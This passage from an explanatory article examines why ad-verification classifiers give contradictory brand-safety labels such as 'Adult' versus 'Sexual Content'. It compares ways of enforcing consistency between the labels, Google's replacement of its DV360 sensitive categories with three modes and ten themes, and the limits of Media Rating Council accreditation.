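A softer alternative is to add a penalty to the training loss whenever the scores break a rule, for example an amount proportional to $s_{\text{sub}} - s_{\text{parent}}$ when that difference is positive. The penalty makes violations rarer in training but can't rule them out on new articles. Allowing some violations is useful if the rule has exceptions, such as swimwear that counts as "Adult" without being sexual content.

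*Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) uses penalties like this to train a model that checks the reasoning of language models. One rule is that the scores for a claim and its negation should add up to 1. A model could satisfy that rule by scoring everything 0.5, so the method needs a second loss term to prevent useless solutions. A safety classifier could similarly avoid the penalty by labeling every article safe, so the penalty only helps alongside training on correct labels.

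A classifier chain predicts the categories in sequence and uses each prediction as an input to the next. If "Adult" comes first, the model for "Sexual Content" can learn to output "unsafe" whenever the "Adult" model does. A plain chain doesn't guarantee this, and a mistake early in the chain can affect every later label. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method, in which separate classifiers for each label feed a sequential model that assigns a probability to whole combinations of labels. The method uses the known rules during training and enforces them when it makes predictions.

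Correcting the scores after prediction takes the least work because it requires no retraining. The provider can raise the parent's score to match the subcategory's, or lower the subcategory's score to match the parent's. It can also calculate the probability of each combination of labels, discard the forbidden one and rescale the rest. The table applies all three corrections to the article with raw scores of 0.7 and 0.4, using a threshold of 0.5. The last row treats the raw scores as independent probabilities.

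| Correction | "Adult" | "Sexual Content" | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.40 | unsafe / safe |
| Raise the parent | 0.70 | 0.70 | unsafe / unsafe |
| Lower the subcategory | 0.40 | 0.40 | safe / safe |
| Discard the forbidden combination | 0.48 | 0.69 | safe / unsafe |

Each correction removes the contradiction, and each gives the article a different pair of labels. The containment rule excludes one of the four possible pairs but doesn't help to choose among the other three.

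In the IAS data, raising the parent would increase "Sexual Content" flags from at most 32 to 179, while lowering the subcategory would cut "Adult" flags from at least 171 to 24. The flagged articles would be the same ones that the either-or and both-required rules block, respectively, but the provider would be choosing for every customer.

Building the rule into the network can work better than correcting its output. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz tested this by classifying points in a square. Points in a small rectangle belonged to the subcategory, and points in either that rectangle or a larger one belonged to the parent category. A network with one output per category, corrected afterwards, did badly when the rectangles were far apart. A network with outputs for "subcategory" and "parent but not subcategory" did badly when they overlapped heavily. A network with the rule built in as a layer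 did well in every position. For a safety classifier, the distance between the rectangles corresponds roughly to how different adult content looks from other sexual content, which an engineer may not know in advance.

### Does forced consistency hide errors?

Forcing labels to agree can spread a mistake. If IAS copied every "Adult" flag to "Sexual Content", the highway article would have two false flags instead of one. Advertisers who avoid only "Sexual Content" would stop bidding on it, and anyone who checked the labels would no longer see a contradiction between the two categories. Copying improves the "Sexual Content" labels only if more than half of the articles flagged under "Adult" alone belong in "Sexual Content". That may well be true, but Smith and colleagues describe too few of these articles to tell.

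The contradictions are also useful because a strict violation points to a wrong label without anyone having to read the article. Forcing the labels to be consistent leaves no violations to count, even though many labels may still be wrong.

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) develops this way of judging classifiers without an answer key. When a classifier sorts ten items into two classes, there are 286 possible tallies of its right and wrong answers. Knowing only how many items it put in each class can reduce these to 35. Comparing its answers with another classifier's may rule out more tallies and never restores any. If the provider has made the two sets of answers match, comparing them no longer shows how the original answers differed.

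A contradiction between labels is a useful warning only to someone who can act on it. Ad-buying software doesn't compare "Adult" with "Sexual Content", so for most advertisers the result just depends on which box they ticked. The provider can give customers consistent labels while keeping the raw scores, counting the violations and sending the worst to human reviewers. In Smith's sample, a reviewer could start with the 36 conflicts at medium or high risk.

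I think this reply is right about advertisers but not about outside auditors, who would lose the evidence unless the provider published its violation counts from before the correction.

Another advantage of the built-in layer over copying is that training can improve both the raw and final scores. But the training labels must also obey the rule. If annotators mark a swimsuit picture as "Adult" but not "Sexual Content", the network can't reproduce both labels, and training will pull the score in opposite directions. The provider therefore has to decide what the categories mean before enforcing a relationship between them.

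### Nested tiers

A provider can avoid some contradictions by nesting its categories. Oracle's *Contextual Intelligence Targeting and Brand Safety segment guide* (2024) listed three segments for adult content: "gb_adult_high", "gb_adult_high_med" and "gb_adult_high_med_low". Each segment after the first includes everything in the one before and adds a milder level of content. The last adds educational and scientific material about sex.

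Three unrelated yes-or-no segments allow eight combinations, while three nested ones allow only four. If the provider gives each page a single risk level and derives the segments from it, the four contradictory combinations can't occur. The guide doesn't explain whether Oracle did this, and we can't tell from the ratings in Smith's study because its tags used Oracle's simpler yes-or-no categories.

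Oracle also had a single category for drugs, tobacco and alcohol, so no second drug label could contradict it. But nesting the risk levels within a category doesn't prevent conflicts between categories. Oracle could still have flagged a report on a murder under "Crime" and missed it under "Death, Injury or Military Conflict".

Some Oracle segments had an explicit rule for missing ratings. An advertiser who bought "Maximum Protection from High Risk Content" avoided every uncategorized page along with the high-risk ones. This kept unrated pages from counting as safe by default, but it also meant withholding bids from new articles.

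### Google's three modes and ten themes

Google has removed most of the overlapping labels from its own controls. Since October 1, 2026, advertisers using Display & Video 360 can no longer exclude 17 sensitive categories, according to Google's *Announced Deprecations*. The list includes "Adult" and "Suggestive", which by definition contained "Adult".

Advertisers now choose one of three inventory modes, called Maximum, Moderate and Limited, and can exclude any of ten themes. Google's *Brand suitability* shows that the modes are nested:

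| Sexual content on the page | Maximum | Moderate | Limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing, or general discussion of sexuality | included | included | included |
| Sensual dancing, or limited clothing in a sexual setting | included | included | excluded |
| Sex as the main topic, or discussion of sex acts | included | excluded | excluded |

*Google drops DV360 sensitive categories, leaving 3 tiers and 10 themes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google made the change to give web, television and audio ads the same protections as YouTube ads, and that it described the old settings as "duplicative". The settings did overlap. *Explaining sensitive categories* (Rijo, 2026) counts three separate vocabularies across Google's advertising products in 2019, one with 16 classifiers, another with nine and a third with six maturity labels.

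The change makes the controls less precise. None of the ten themes is specifically about sex, drugs, alcohol or gambling. An advertiser who wants to avoid news about drug dealing can exclude the theme "News (sensitive)", but also loses news about accidents and other crimes. To avoid documentaries about drug dealing, the advertiser has to choose Moderate or Limited, and also loses documentaries with strong profanity and programs about sex. PPC Land's *Google cuts two DV360 brand safety exclusion controls on October 1* (2026) gives the example of a financial company whose contract forbids ads beside one defined type of content. No mode matches that type exactly, so the company has to block more or less than the contract requires. Google published no table matching the old categories to the new settings.

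Having fewer labels is an improvement because advertisers can no longer mistakenly choose "Adult" when they needed "Suggestive", but it may not remove the contradictions. In its announcement, as Rijo quotes it, Google describes the signals behind the old categories as "now integrated" into the modes and themes. If the old classifiers still run, they can still disagree about a page. Google's software then has to settle the disagreement before choosing a mode, and an advertiser sees only the result. A wrong decision costs the publisher just as much as before, but outsiders have less evidence of the error.

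The new controls also overlap somewhat. The theme "Games (mature)" covers video games with sexually suggestive content, while Limited mode is supposed to exclude most suggestive content. If Google's software put a game under the theme because of suggestive content and also allowed it in Limited mode, the two results would be hard to reconcile.

IAS's contradictory categories are unaffected. Google kept ratings from other companies as a separate option, and its help page still lists IAS's "Adult" and "Drugs" settings next to a field for the numbered segments.

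### Shared definitions, appeals and a benchmark

Smith and colleagues want the whole industry to adopt a common framework that defines each category and gives concrete examples of every risk level. These definitions would settle whether "Adult" falls within "Sexual Content", and therefore which opposite labels are strict violations. A classifier could still fail to follow the definitions, so the proposal also includes regular audits by outsiders.

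The team's proposed benchmark of human-labeled articles could show which of two contradictory labels is wrong. Providers might tune their systems to a fixed set of articles, so an auditor would need to withhold some or replace them regularly. Publishers would also be able to appeal ratings, and providers would have to explain them. An explanation would be valuable in a case like the Samsung article. An appeal could correct that label, but a news story may have lost most of its readers by the time the provider responds.

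Enforcement is the weak part of the plan. Smith and colleagues expect providers to resist at first, but argue that because advertisers and publishers pay for the tools, they can overcome this by collectively demanding compliance. Collective demands have been legally risky for advertisers since X's lawsuit over GARM, and court orders bar the largest agencies from agreeing on common standards. Individual companies can still write requirements into their own contracts, and a provider can publish better definitions without anyone else's agreement.

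### What accreditation checks

The Media Rating Council (MRC), a US nonprofit, already audits companies that measure advertising. In *Policy for Property-Level Ad Verification Representations*, Ivie, Torrieri and colleagues (2025) distinguish two MRC accreditations. "Property-level ad verification" covers classification of sites and pages from their text and keywords, while "content-level brand safety" also requires analysis of images, video and audio. Few companies have applied for the content-level accreditation, and even fewer have received it.

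After a six-month grace period, the policy forbids companies that hold only the first accreditation from marketing the service as "Brand Safety". It also requires them to disclose how long they keep a rating, how often they revisit pages, and when an unrated page inherits its site's rating. Those disclosures would help show whether a contradiction comes from an old or missing rating.

Neither accreditation defines "safe" for advertisers. Smith and colleagues note that the Media Rating Council's (MRC) guidelines contain no specific definitions or examples of safe and unsafe content. The MRC's *Existing Guidance on AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) says that the council's standards cover quality control, monitoring and disclosure for AI models, but that several areas lack defined metrics or need guidance on minimum requirements.

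IAS's accreditation has become narrower. An October letter from the Media Rating Council (2024) included property-level verification for English-language pages. The study's crawl probably took place a few weeks earlier, so the accreditation evidently didn't prevent contradictory labels, though whether it covered the ratings in publishers' tags is unclear.

Integral Ad Science (IAS) still listed property-level verification among its accredited products in June 2026. The Media Rating Council's (2026) accreditation letter of July 9 no longer mentions it. The letter covers ad counts, whether ads were visible, and fraudulent traffic. It gives no reason for the omission, which came less than three months after the grace period for the new policy ended. Advertisers therefore can't infer from the accreditation that anyone has audited IAS's "Adult" or "Drugs" labels.

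Google's accreditation covers brand safety, but only on YouTube. According to Google, an earlier round covered the inventory modes and the reporting of a platform-wide error rate, but a single error rate can't show whether related labels contradict each other. Rijo also notes that the accreditation doesn't cover television devices, even though the modes have governed television ads bought through Display & Video 360 since October.

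An MRC auditor could test for contradictions without waiting for a benchmark or an industry-wide list. The provider would state which of its categories contain others, and the auditor would count how often the labels contradict those relationships, before and after any automatic correction.
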